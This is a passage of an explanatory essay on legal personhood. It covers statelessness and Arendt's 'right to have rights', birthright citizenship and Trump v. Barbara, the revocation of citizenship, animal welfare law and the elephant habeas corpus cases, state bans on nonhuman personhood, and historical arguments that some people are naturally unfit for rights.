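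Since 2025 American writers have argued over whether his term applies to the United States. The law professor Aziz Huq wrote in *The Atlantic* that spring that the Trump administration was creating a dual state, in which most people would notice little change in the courts. In October Pema Levy warned in *Mother Jones* that the Supreme Court could turn the country into one. Writers who think the term applies can cite the more than a hundred Venezuelans whom the government flew to a prison in El Salvador in March 2025, under a 1798 law, without giving them a hearing.

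In April the Supreme Court ruled that people facing removal under that law must have notice and a chance to challenge their removal before a judge. The ruling came too late for the men already in El Salvador, but it denied the government the power to decide for itself which cases the courts may hear. That power defined the prerogative state, and German judges had conceded it to the police by 1935. The comparison with Germany would be much stronger if American judges also conceded it, or if officials ignored rulings like this one without consequences.

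## Statelessness and the loss of citizenship

The Venezuelans whom the United States flew to El Salvador could own property and sue in American courts, but as foreigners they had no secure right to stay in the United States. Once they were in a Salvadoran prison, those rights were of little use. Venezuela's government got them released in July 2025 by exchanging prisoners for them, but a stateless person has no government to negotiate such an exchange.

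A stateless person is someone whom no state considers its national. In 1941 Germany made most German Jews living abroad stateless by decree. Hannah Arendt, a refugee who had already lost her German nationality, wrote the best-known account of what that loss means.

### Arendt's argument

Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish political thinker, fled Germany in 1933 and became an American citizen in 1951. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, published that year, she started from the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which held that people have rights by nature, before any government grants them. In practice, people depended on the courts and police of a state to enforce these rights, and states enforced them mainly for their own members.

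While nearly everyone had a state, few people noticed that human rights depended on having one in practice. In 1921, the Soviet government took citizenship from more than a million Russians who had fled the revolution, and other governments followed its example. In theory, these people still had human rights, but Arendt observed that those rights failed them exactly when they had nothing else to rely on, because no authority considered itself responsible for them. A country that didn't want them could not lawfully deport them, since no other country would let them in, so police smuggled them across borders at night or held them in camps.

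Hannah Arendt concluded that the stateless had lost something more basic than liberty or property. A convict loses his liberty, but a court has heard him and the law still limits how long he must serve. The stateless had lost a place in the world "which makes opinions significant and actions effective". People need to belong to a community in which somebody has to hear their claims before they can have any particular right. Arendt called the right to belong to such a community "the right to have rights". She thought that humanity as a whole would have to guarantee it, and doubted that this was possible.

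Arendt proposed testing whether someone had been forced outside the law by asking whether committing a small burglary would leave him better off. Police could lock up a stateless man without trial merely for being in the country, but if he stole something, he would get a lawyer, a judge and a fixed sentence. A criminal trial would therefore improve his position, whereas for the slave Amy it was a burden that came with none of the benefits of personhood.

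Arendt also wrote that slaves still belonged to some kind of human community, because their masters needed their labour. She was right that people whom nobody needs face a particular danger, but her comparison understates the harm of slavery. Lydia, whom John Mann shot in North Carolina, had a place in society, but no court would hear a claim from her either.

### Whether human rights law has answered her

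Seyla Benhabib, in *The Rights of Others* (2004), points out that Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights" uses the word "right" in two senses. The rights are ordinary legal rights, which a community enforces, and the right to have them is a moral claim to membership, addressed to all human beings. Benhabib thinks Arendt never justified this claim. Her own justification is Kant's idea that people owe one another reasons they could all accept. She argues that nobody could accept being shut out forever because of race, sex or birthplace. A state may therefore set conditions for citizenship, such as years of residence, but may not permanently bar resident foreigners from it.

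Human rights law has also moved in Benhabib's direction. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to recognition as a person (Article 6) and a right to a nationality (Article 15). The Declaration did not bind governments, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, made the right to recognition binding, even in emergencies. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone within a member state's jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. The refugees Arendt wrote about had no court like the European Court of Human Rights, which in *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012) ordered Italy to pay €15,000 each to Somalis and Eritreans whom its ships had picked up at sea and taken back to Libya.

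Ayten Gündoğdu accepts that these changes matter, but argues in *Rightlessness in an Age of Rights* (2015) that they have not solved the problem because migrants' legal personhood is precarious. An asylum seeker in detention has rights on paper, but her release may depend on an official's discretion or on whether a doctor's report arouses sympathy. Gündoğdu also argues that Arendt did not oppose human rights but exposed a difficulty with them that people have to keep working on, as undocumented migrants in France did in the 1990s when they occupied churches and demanded residence papers.

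Arendt's premise that rights depend on governments to enforce them still largely holds. The European Court of Human Rights has no police, so it relies on governments to pay what it awards. The position of refugees like those she described has improved most where governments have accepted the authority of international judges, but those governments seldom make people stateless.

### How people become stateless

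The 1954 convention, one of two treaties that deal directly with statelessness, sets minimum standards for the treatment of stateless people. They must have access to the courts, and governments must treat them at least as well as other foreigners when they buy property. Those living lawfully in a country can get travel documents.

Under the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, a state must give its nationality to a child born on its territory who would otherwise have none, although it may make the child apply later and meet conditions. It may not normally take nationality from someone who has no other. The main exceptions are fraud and, if the state reserved the power when it joined, serious disloyalty. Article 9 forbids, without exception, taking nationality from anyone on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds.

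Many people become stateless without any official deciding that they should. In 24 countries women still cannot pass on their nationality on the same terms as men, according to EnQuête's *Le HCR appelle à mettre fin à cette forme durable d’exclusion* (2026), a report on a briefing by the UN refugee agency. If a woman from one of these countries has a child with a stateless man, the child may be stateless too.

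Others lose their nationality when a state breaks up. In 1991, a Soviet citizen living outside the republic where she was born might have found that neither that republic nor the one where she lived recognized her as a citizen. People can also lose their nationality because of poor records. Global Voices (2026), a news site, explains that to prove their citizenship, Indians born after 2003 must show that one parent was a citizen and the other was a citizen or lawfully in the country. In 2019, nearly 40% of Indian children under five had no birth certificate.

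The Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar, are the largest stateless group. Myanmar's citizenship law of 1982 reserves full citizenship mainly for "national races" and for ethnic groups that settled there before 1823, a year before Britain's first war with Burma. The government decides which groups qualify, and it left the Rohingya off its list. People whose families arrived before independence in 1948 could apply for a lesser citizenship if they had conclusive evidence of this. Few villagers had papers that old, and officials often required applicants to register as "Bengali", which implied that they were foreigners.

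In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh and burned many of their villages. Win Myat Aye, a government minister, said that burnt land passed to government management by law. The government thus took over land from people who were not there to claim it and whom it did not regard as citizens entitled to return.

Judges in the Dominican Republic made people stateless by reinterpreting the constitutional phrase "in transit". From 1929 the constitution gave citizenship to everyone born in the country except the children of diplomats and of foreigners in transit. Immigration rules of 1939 described transit as a stay of no more than ten days. Juliana Deguis Pierre, born there in 1984 to Haitian parents, had a Dominican birth certificate. When she applied for an identity card in 2008, officials refused and kept the certificate. She sued, and in 2013 the Constitutional Court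 ruled that foreigners without legal residence had always counted as in transit, however long they stayed. It ordered officials to search the birth registers back to 1929 for similar cases.

Estimates of the number affected exceeded 200,000. After protests abroad, a 2014 law restored citizenship to people whose births officials had registered, but required the others to register as foreigners and apply for naturalisation later. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights condemned the ruling that year. The Constitutional Court replied that the country had never validly accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction.

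Deguis Pierre does not quite fit Arendt's description, because her country's highest constitutional court heard her case. She had standing to sue, a part of legal personhood that Dred Scott lacked, but the judges ruled that she had never been a citizen.

The UN refugee agency counted about 4.5 million people who were stateless or of undetermined nationality at the end of 2025. Most live in Bangladesh, Ivory Coast, Thailand and Myanmar, and only 46,000 acquired citizenship that year, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP (2026). The true number is probably higher, since people without papers are hard to count. EnQuête reports that 94 countries have reformed their laws since 2014 and that Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan have resolved every known case of statelessness.

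### Birthright citizenship and *Trump v. Barbara*

A country that gives citizenship to everyone born on its soil prevents most statelessness within one generation. The United States adopted such a rule in 1868 through the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires that the person be "subject to the jurisdiction" of the country. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to read that condition more narrowly. They were to stop recognising a child as a citizen if the mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A baby born in Houston whose mother was a nurse on a temporary visa and whose father was a foreign student would no longer have counted as a citizen.

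Parents sued, and federal courts blocked the order. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion for a majority of five.

Roberts started from English common law, under which the king owed protection to everyone born in his realm and they owed him allegiance. The parents' status did not matter. English law had once ordered Roma people out of the country on pain of death, yet their children born there were the king's subjects. American states kept the rule after independence until Southern states abandoned it to exclude Black people, and *Dred Scott* imposed that exclusion on the whole country. Roberts read the Fourteenth Amendment as restoring the common-law rule.

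He then read "jurisdiction" in its ordinary legal sense, the power to govern. A foreign diplomat's family is largely exempt from American law, so a diplomat's child is not subject to that power. Tourists, people who have overstayed their visas, and their children have no such exemption. The court had already applied the common-law rule in 1898, when it recognised the citizenship of Wong Kim Ark, who was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents.

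Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed only that the order was unlawful. Congress had copied the amendment's wording into a statute in 1940 and again in 1952, when the 1898 decision was well known, so he thought the statute adopted that decision's list of exceptions. But he did not think the constitution fixed that list permanently. In his view, mass illegal immigration was a new circumstance, and Congress could create new exceptions resembling the old ones.

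Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that the amendment covers people born in the country and domiciled there, meaning it is their permanent home. Thomas wrote that freed slaves had no other homeland, whereas temporary visitors remained attached to theirs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a summary for Congress, Gorsuch questioned whether the order could lawfully apply to children of people who had settled in the country in violation of immigration law, since those children might also be domiciled there.

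Justice Samuel Alito would have limited birthright citizenship to children who owe allegiance to no other country. The majority did not fully answer one of his arguments. Federal criminal law had applied to many crimes in tribal territory since 1817, so members of tribes were subject to the government's power. Yet everyone agreed that the Fourteenth Amendment had not made their children citizens, and John Elk was refused the vote in Omaha for this reason. Roberts answered that the United States had given up part of its jurisdiction to the tribes, as it does with foreign diplomats. This explains the exception, but it makes jurisdiction a matter of degree, which the majority's simple definition was supposed to avoid.

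The alternatives have worse problems. Many countries automatically give nationality to their citizens' children born abroad, so Alito's test would exclude the children of many lawful, settled immigrants. He therefore had to make an exception for parents who had done everything they could to become Americans. A domicile test is uncertain and open to abuse. Roberts noted that Francis Wharton, one of the nineteenth-century scholars behind it, had argued that the Chinese "as a population" could not be domiciled in the United States. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that in 1866 Senator Lyman Trumbull first proposed citizenship for "all persons of African descent" born in the country, and a day later offered a bill covering all persons instead. This counts against Thomas's view that the later amendment covered only people in a position like the freed slaves'.

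Most of the children covered by the order would have inherited a foreign nationality, but some would have been stateless, such as a child of a stateless father and a mother whose country does not let women pass on citizenship. The United States has joined neither convention on statelessness, so it would have had no treaty duty to prevent this.

Trump asked Congress to legislate. According to Brookings' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, rejects Trump order* (2026), leading Republicans replied that only a constitutional amendment would work, and an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. But the Court decided the constitutional question by a single vote, and a later court could take Kavanaugh's view.

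### What American judges made of Arendt's phrase

Roberts ended his opinion by writing that citizenship "was the right to have rights". He cited neither Arendt nor Earl Warren, the chief justice who had brought the phrase into American law in two cases decided on the same day in 1958.

In *Perez v. Brownell* the majority let Congress take citizenship from an American who had voted in a Mexican election. Warren dissented, calling citizenship "nothing less than the right to have rights". Albert Trop, the plaintiff in *Trop v. Dulles*, was a private in the Second World War who escaped from a military prison in Casablanca and gave himself up within a day. A court martial convicted him of desertion, and in 1952 he learned that he had lost his citizenship because of the conviction. Warren, writing for four of the five justices who ruled for Trop, held that taking away his citizenship was a cruel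 and unusual punishment because it destroyed a person's status in organised society. In 1967 the court overruled *Perez* and held in *Afroyim v. Rusk* that Congress cannot take away citizenship without the citizen's consent.

The phrase "the right to have rights" changed its meaning as others took it up. Arendt meant a claim to belong somewhere, which a stateless person has precisely because no state will meet it. Warren meant citizenship itself, which a stateless person by definition lacks. Roberts explained it as the freedom to take part in the political community, which leaves out most of what Arendt's refugees were missing. They needed somewhere to live and a judge who would hear them, and a country can give both to people who are not its citizens.

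### Governments that take citizenship back

Other governments have recently made it easier to revoke citizenship. In February 2023 Nicaragua put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States and took away their nationality. Days later its judges took nationality from 94 other critics, including the novelist Sergio Ramírez, and ordered the confiscation of their property. The German decree of 1941 had also combined loss of nationality with loss of property. Nicaragua had joined the 1961 convention ten years earlier and was clearly violating Article 9. Spain offered the exiles citizenship, but this did not restore their property.

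Cambodia has not joined the convention. In 2025 its legislators amended the constitution and then passed a law allowing the government to revoke the citizenship of people who conspire with foreign powers against the national interest. The law applies even to people who have been Cambodian from birth, and "national interest" is vague enough that the government could use the law against an opposition politician who asks foreign governments for sanctions.

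Kuwait has revoked citizenship on a far larger scale. By May 2025 the news agency AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who lost it in less than a year, most of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. Many had given up their original nationality to become Kuwaiti. Kuwaiti courts generally treat nationality as a matter for the government, so a woman who thought officials had made a mistake could do little more than petition a committee the government had set up.

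The United States government can strip naturalised citizens of their citizenship only if they did not qualify for it or lied to get it, and it must prove this to a judge with clear and convincing evidence. From 1990 to 2017 it filed about eleven such cases a year. In June 2025 the Justice Department told its lawyers to give these cases priority, and that December *The New York Times* reported that immigration officials were to refer 100 to 200 a month. The legal test had not changed, so this is far from Kuwait's practice. But the cases are civil, so defendants who cannot afford a lawyer are not given one. Naturalised citizens also have more reason to worry about old mistakes on a form than citizens born American, who face no such inquiry.

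### What a noncitizen can still do

Foreigners in most countries can own goods, make contracts and sue. Alito, who wanted a narrower rule for citizenship, observed that the difference between citizens and foreigners mattered less in the United States before the Civil War than it does today. Immigration was unrestricted, and in some places foreigners could vote. The Constitution let foreigners sue Americans in federal court, so a British visitor could have brought a claim there against Dred Scott's owner, but Scott himself could not because Taney counted him as neither a citizen nor a foreigner.

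The Fourteenth Amendment also protects "any person", and in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) the U.S. Supreme Court used it to protect Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco from officials who refused permits to nearly all of them. But from 1913 California barred foreigners who were ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland. Federal law then let only white people and people of African descent naturalise, so the ban fell mainly on Japanese farmers. Many bought land in the names of their American-born children and managed it as guardians. California tried to stop them, but in *Oyama v. California* (1948) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state could not take land from a citizen on the ground that his Japanese father had paid for it.

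Stateless people often have the same legal capacity as other foreigners but cannot prove who they are. EnQuête reports that missing documents can prevent them from registering a birth, marrying, owning property or opening a bank account. In Hohfeld's terms, they may have the power to contract, but banks and land registries will deal only with people who can show papers.

Citizenship also ordinarily gives people immunity from expulsion by their own state. Nicaragua had to take away its critics' nationality to expel them. Foreigners lack this immunity, which weakens their other rights. An undocumented worker in the United States can sue her employer for unpaid wages, but if the employer threatens to report her to the immigration authorities, she has to decide whether the wages are worth the risk of deportation.

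## Animals as property, and laws against nonhuman personhood

Animals cannot own property or sue, whereas stateless people can, even if missing papers make this hard in practice. The law treats animals as property, which the owner may normally sell or have killed. Yet most countries also punish cruelty to animals, and some have laws stating that animals can feel.

### How a cruelty statute works

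Idaho's cruelty law is fairly typical of the United States. It requires people to give animals in their care wholesome food and clean water. It also forbids torturing animals or killing them maliciously, which it defines as acting wrongfully and "without just cause or excuse". A man who starves his horse therefore breaks a legal duty, but the horse cannot sue him, and nobody can sue in its name. A case depends on the police investigating and a prosecutor deciding to bring charges, and any fine goes to the government. Unless a court takes the horse away, the man may still sell it. South Carolina's fine for murdering a slave also left the owner's other powers intact.

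The statute then exempts several activities, including normal animal husbandry, the humane slaughter of farm animals and research at recognised institutions. American farmers commonly castrate piglets without pain relief, and because the practice is normal, the cruelty law does not apply. Someone who did the same to a puppy at home could be prosecuted, even though the pain is probably similar, because the exemption depends on the owner's business.

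Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises more animals than most cruelty laws do, but it requires nothing of their owners. It covers all vertebrates other than humans, as well as octopuses, crabs, lobsters and their relatives, and ministers may add other invertebrates. A committee set up by the Act can report on whether ministers gave "all due regard" to a policy's effects on the welfare of animals as sentient beings. If ministers subsidised larger chicken farms, for example, the committee could report that they had not properly considered the birds' welfare. The responsible minister would have to respond in Parliament within three months, but could keep the subsidy. The Act created no offence and did not ban boiling lobsters alive.

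### Whether ownership defeats welfare laws

The American law professor Gary Francione thinks animal welfare laws will keep failing as long as animals are property. Most of these laws forbid only unnecessary suffering, so a judge has to weigh the animal's pain against the owner's reasons for causing it. Francione argues that the owner wins almost automatically, because the law already lets him use the animal for profit and any suffering that serves that use counts as necessary. Judges also tend to assume that owners will not damage their own property without reason, much as Judge Ruffin assumed about slaveholders in *State v. Mann*. Francione therefore wants every animal that can feel to have the right not to be property.

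The Nonhuman Rights Project, an organisation that brings lawsuits for animals, has also argued that animals cannot hold legal rights because they are property, and so legal things. Kurki thinks this rests on a mistaken belief that everything must be either a person or a thing. On his account, a legal thing is something that people can own, and the law can protect the interests of an owned being. Liebman (2026) similarly argues in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (*Wake Forest Law Review*) that a duty not to torture an animal, imposed for the animal's sake, gives the animal a right. In Utah, animals can even benefit from property, because an owner can set up a valid trust for a pet. On this view, animals already hold some of the incidents of personhood, though too few to be persons.

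These positions are compatible, since Francione is mainly concerned with how strong the protection is. A right that gives way to any normal farming practice is weak, and Liebman accepts that the exceptions are numerous. But ownership does not explain all of the weakness. Idaho law treats both dogs and pigs as property but protects dogs far better. New York has banned most people from using elephants in entertainment without ending anyone's ownership of an elephant. The number of people who earn a living from a use seems to matter at least as much as ownership. Francione could reply that the law simply follows the value that owners place on their animals. Even so, abolishing ownership might do little for an animal that people still wanted to eat, just as having no owner did not protect a medieval outlaw.

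### The elephant cases

The Nonhuman Rights Project has tried to get round the limits of cruelty law by using habeas corpus, the writ that freed James Somerset and Standing Bear. In 2018 it applied to a New York court on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since the 1970s. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because the two were hostile to each other. The organisation argued that Happy had a right to bodily liberty because, according to its experts, elephants are self-aware, feel empathy and direct their own behaviour. It wanted the court to send her to a sanctuary, but did not claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law.

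Wills (2023), in *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022*, reports that the trial court found the arguments for moving Happy, a Bronx Zoo elephant, "extremely persuasive" but "regrettably" followed earlier decisions against other animals. New York's highest court also ruled against her, five to two, in June 2022 (Los Angeles Times, *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn't a person, court rules*, 2022).

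In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that the writ of habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", however intelligent another animal may be. She wrote that the writ normally secures immediate release, whereas supporters of Happy, an elephant, wanted to move her from one confinement to another. She also argued that a ruling in Happy's favour would threaten farming, medical research and the keeping of pets. DiFiore pointed out that farmers routinely confine cows, pigs and chickens far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy, and that courts would have no clear way of deciding which species could use the writ.

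Judge Rowan Wilson began his dissent with Ota Benga, an African man whom the same zoo had exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson thought humans should have greater rights than elephants, but he pointed out that judges had used habeas corpus for slaves when the law classed them as property. DiFiore called the comparison "odious".

*Somerset* partly supports both the majority and Wilson. Mansfield granted the writ to a man whom Virginia's law classed as property, so ownership alone does not rule out habeas corpus. But he released Somerset because no English law authorised the detention, and state and federal laws do authorise zoos to keep elephants. Wilson therefore had to argue that a court may end a confinement that is lawful but unjust, after weighing its value to the zoo and the public against its harm to the animal. The majority could fairly object that judges would have no settled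 rule for deciding where an animal is better off. Its objection that a transfer is not a release is less convincing, because courts have long used habeas corpus to move a child from one parent's custody to the other's, which does not set the child at liberty either.

The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and that animals are sentient and more than mere objects. Advocates had hoped these facts would decide the case, but the court still refused to let anyone use the writ of habeas corpus for Happy, partly because the many people who own animals would have had to defend similar claims.

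In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a similar claim for five elderly African elephants called Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. All six participating justices agreed. The trial judge had to assume that the organisation's allegations were true, and on that basis accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. He dismissed the case anyway because the zoo was keeping them lawfully.

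The Colorado justices relied more on the text of a statute than the New York judges had. Colorado's law gives habeas corpus to "any person", and the justices read this as meaning human beings. Another Colorado statute defines "person" to include companies and any "other legal entity", so the word alone does not establish that only human beings qualify. The justices' stronger argument was that legislators who meant to let elephants sue would have said so plainly. Since the elephants were not persons, they had no standing, and the court did not need to decide whether their confinement was justified.

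American courts had rejected every such petition by the organisation up to that point. Hawaii's intermediate appeals court rejected another in a six-page order in January 2026, according to *Hawaii Court of Appeals Elephants Are Not Persons* (2026), a scornful post on the law blog inversecondemnation.

Some judges abroad have been more receptive. In Argentina, one court described animals as holders of rights in a case about Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo, and another then declared her a nonhuman person. An appeal court struck out that declaration, but Sandra still left the zoo and now lives in a sanctuary in Florida.

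### Rights, duties and infants

DiFiore also argued that legal personhood is often connected to the capacity to bear duties, which animals lack. A Connecticut court had given the same reason in 2019 for rejecting a petition for three elephants. Infants are again a counterexample. Utah's highest court has held that children under five cannot be liable for negligence, yet an adult could ask for habeas corpus on behalf of a kidnapped newborn.

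DiFiore seems to have anticipated this, because she wrote that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". The legal scholar Richard Cupp defends a fuller version of the argument, in which people who can never take part in a social contract are still persons because of the kind of being they are. This protects infants and severely disabled adults, but if they have rights because they are human, their own capacity for duties is irrelevant and the argument from duties is redundant. Cupp's version also does not explain why the relevant kind should be the species. The capacity for duties has not guaranteed rights either, as the slave Amy's conviction showed.

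The simpler rule, that the writ protects human beings, has a better defence. If judges freed elephants because they passed a test of intelligence or autonomy, someone might propose the same test for people. There is a precedent, since Congress once made the Winnebago prove their intelligence and prudence before they could become citizens. A rule that covers every human being without a test avoids this danger. It need not exclude all other animals, since legislators could add elephants by name.

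### Statutes against nonhuman personhood

The New York and Colorado courts both advised campaigners to take their case to the legislature. When Liebman's article appeared in April 2026, Idaho and Utah had statutes in force that denied personhood to animals.

Idaho's 2022 statute bars granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The first draft used only the word "animals", which would have included human beings, and did not mention companies. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, returned to the committee within a week with a version that added "nonhuman" and preserved the status of companies and municipalities. She said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her attention. The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

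Utah's 2024 statute passed by 58 votes to 11 in the House and 19 to 6 in the Senate. It forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood for anything on a longer list, which includes plants, land, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Campaigners had wanted legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up, and a survey had found that 60% of people in Utah supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged the statute in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the statute was constitutional.

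Two other states have passed narrower laws. Since 2020, Florida has barred local governments from giving legal rights to animals, plants or rivers, but the state itself can still do so. North Dakota's legislators considered a ban like Idaho's in 2023, then replaced it with a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes.

The scope of the Idaho and Utah bans is unclear. Utah defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or another legal person, yet its cruelty law already protects animals from torture. Liebman asks whether a judge in either state could still recognise an animal as the victim of a crime, or could give a sentient robot a right to electricity but no right to own property. The bans most likely leave existing protections in place but stop courts from letting an animal sue or treating it as a person in general. They mostly bind courts,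 agencies and towns, because a later legislature could repeal them.

Liebman, who runs an animal law programme, makes a strong case that the sponsors exaggerated the threat. Nichols told colleagues that a planned brothel in Texas was about to give workers' rights to its robots. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and Houston's council had banned such businesses. The votes split largely along party lines, with Democrats casting 34 of the 39 votes against the bills in the two states.

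He concludes that legal personhood has no stable meaning and that political power decides who has it. That probably goes too far. A rule that limits personhood to human beings and the organisations they create is fairly clear, and the New York and Colorado judges were applying something close to it. Its weakness is that it includes no reason for drawing the line there, so campaigners have no argument to disprove.

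The exception for organisations also complicates the ban on personhood for AI. Linda Halsey argues that the Idaho statute conflicts with the legal personhood of companies run by AI systems. Idaho's courts could not recognise such a system as a person, but they would still recognise the company, which could own property, make contracts and sue while the system made its decisions.

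## Arguments that some people are naturally unfit for rights

New York's judges refused to free Happy the elephant partly because animals cannot bear duties. For more than two thousand years, philosophers, priests and lawyers made similar arguments about human beings. Most of these arguments have the same form:

1. The members of some group lack a capacity, such as foresight or self-control.
2. Only people with that capacity are entitled to run their own lives.
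3. Therefore other people may rule the group's members, or even own them.

Nearly everyone accepts this reasoning for small children. Parents decide when a three-year-old may cross the road because she cannot judge the traffic. But their power ends when she grows up, and they are supposed to use it for her good. Someone who defends slavery this way has to show that a whole group permanently lacks the capacity to make its own decisions, and explain why this entitles anyone to profit from its members.

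### Aristotle's natural slave

When Aristotle wrote about slavery in the fourth century BC, some Greeks already held that only law made one person a slave and another free, and that slavery was therefore unjust. In the *Politics*, he replied that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, a natural slave can follow another person's reasoning but cannot reason well enough to direct himself. Aristotle thought such a person was better off under a master, just as the body is better off under the soul and tame animals under people. He gave men's rule over women as another example of such rule and took it for granted.

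Aristotle also made admissions that weaken his case for natural slavery. He thought nature intends to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but conceded that "the opposite often happens". He accepted that the quality of a soul cannot be seen, that good parents do not always have good children, and that an unjust war could make a slave of a nobleman.

If Aristotle was right, much of the slavery around him was unjust. Athenians bought war captives and the children of slaves without examining how well they reasoned, and had no reliable way to find out. Aristotle reports that Greeks disliked calling other Greeks slaves and kept the word for barbarians, meaning foreigners. In practice, then, they used foreign birth, which was easy to recognise, in place of the mental difference his theory required.

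### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

In 1550 Charles V, king of Spain, asked a panel of theologians and lawyers at Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly conquer the peoples of the Americas. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, defended the conquest. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapa in Mexico, opposed it. Sepúlveda did not hear Las Casas speak and answered him from a written summary (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, 2023).

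Sepúlveda had already made his case in a dialogue, excerpted in Columbia College's *The New World*. His spokesman, Democrates, argues that people of inferior intelligence and barbarous customs are natural slaves, and that a wiser nation may make war on them if they refuse to obey. He ranks the Indians as far below the Spanish as children are below adults, or women below men.

The Mexicans were hard to fit into this theory because they had planned cities, trade and elected kings. Democrates answers that these things prove only that they are not bears or monkeys. He treats their willing obedience to their kings as a sign that they were born to serve. Since he also holds that resistance gave Spain a just cause for war, no behaviour could have counted against his argument.

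The sceptic in the dialogue, Leopold, asks what should happen if a prince of Tunis inherits the throne but is less wise than his younger brothers. Democrates replies that the wisest should rule in principle, but that removing a lawful prince might do more harm than good. By the same reasoning, the rulers of Mexico should have been left in place, since their overthrow cost an enormous number of lives.

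Las Casas answered Sepúlveda in *In Defense of the Indians* (Las Casas, translated by Poole, 1974). He pointed out that Aristotle used "barbarian" both for people without laws and for foreign peoples with lawful kingdoms. He argued that the Indians belonged to the second group because they had judges, cities and commercial contracts. He added that a Roman historian had called the Spanish barbaric and wild, and asked whether this gave the Romans the right to divide Sepúlveda's ancestors among themselves and make them dig for gold.

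Las Casas also objected to Sepúlveda's evidence. Sepúlveda had relied on the chronicler Oviedo, who inspected gold for the crown in the colonies and whom Las Casas counted among the plunderers. Las Casas said Sepúlveda should have asked the missionaries, who had lived with the Indians for years and taught them grammar and music. The missionaries had interests of their own, since they wanted to run the conversion of the Indians without soldiers, but they did know the Indians firsthand.

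His most important argument did not depend on evidence about the Indians. Even if they were dull, he wrote, cleverer people had no right to force them to submit. He argued that everyone has a duty to be virtuous, but that nobody may punish a man for lacking virtue if he harms no one and does not rebel.

The panel declared no winner. According to PBS's *All the World is Human*, Charles V sided with Las Casas in principle but did not stop the conquest. A Spanish law of 1542 had already banned enslaving the Indians, yet colonists went on forcing them to work under other arrangements. Spain was also importing enslaved Africans, which Las Casas had once recommended and later regretted. Rejecting the idea that Indians were natural slaves did fairly little to stop Spaniards from exploiting them.

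### Cobb and Stephens on race

Thomas Cobb, a Georgia lawyer who owned 23 slaves, published a treatise on slave law in 1858. Finkelman (1999), in *Thomas R.R. Cobb and the Law of Negro Slavery*, shows how Cobb mixed useful legal analysis with racial theory, partly to persuade Northern lawyers. Cobb conceded that enslaving one's equals violated natural law, so his whole case for slavery depended on the claim that black people were inferior.

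Cobb claimed that black children learned as quickly as white ones until they had to reason, and then fell behind. He called black people lazy by nature but capable of long exertion, and natural liars who were often remarkably faithful. As Finkelman points out, Cobb ignored these contradictions. Each trait helped justify part of slave law. If slaves were lazy, masters had to force them to work, and if they were liars, courts had reason to distrust their testimony. Cobb cited the prison records of the free states as proof of dishonesty, but racism led to many prosecutions of black people there.

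Cobb held that slavery was legitimate only if it made Africans happier and better developed than freedom would. Slaves were in the best position to judge whether it did, and thousands of them had run away.

Alexander Stephens was vice-president of the Confederacy, the government formed by the seceding slave states. In his 1861 *Cornerstone Speech*, he called slavery the black man's "natural and normal condition". He said that Jefferson and most other leading men of the founding period were wrong to believe that slavery violated the laws of nature.

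### Evidence that exclusion produced

Opponents of women's rights also appealed to nature. They said that women were suited to the home and to obedience, that men had ruled nearly everywhere, and that most women accepted this. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that long custom proved little, because men had first gained their power by being stronger, and every ruling group, such as the slaveholders of the American South, finds its own rule natural. He added that women's silence proved little either, since a wife who complained of her husband remained in his power.

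Mill mainly argued that what people called women's nature was artificial. Parents and teachers had trained girls to be submissive and discouraged their other abilities, so nobody could know what women would be like without that training. He added that the law did not need to forbid women from doing something they could not do, and that if they could do it but less well than men, competition would keep them out.

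Mill's argument discredits the evidence for women's inferiority without proving that the sexes are equal, and he did not claim that it did. English law provided better evidence against women's supposed incapacity. A woman lost most of her legal powers when she married and regained them if her husband died. Neither event changed her abilities, so incapacity cannot have been the real reason for coverture.

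Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used slave law in much the same way. In a speech of 1852 he refused to argue that slaves were human, because Southern legislators had already admitted it by punishing anyone who taught a slave to read. Nobody passed such laws about animals, he said. He had seen the fear behind these laws as a boy in Baltimore, when his mistress began teaching him the alphabet and her husband stopped her because he thought learning would make the boy unfit to be a slave.

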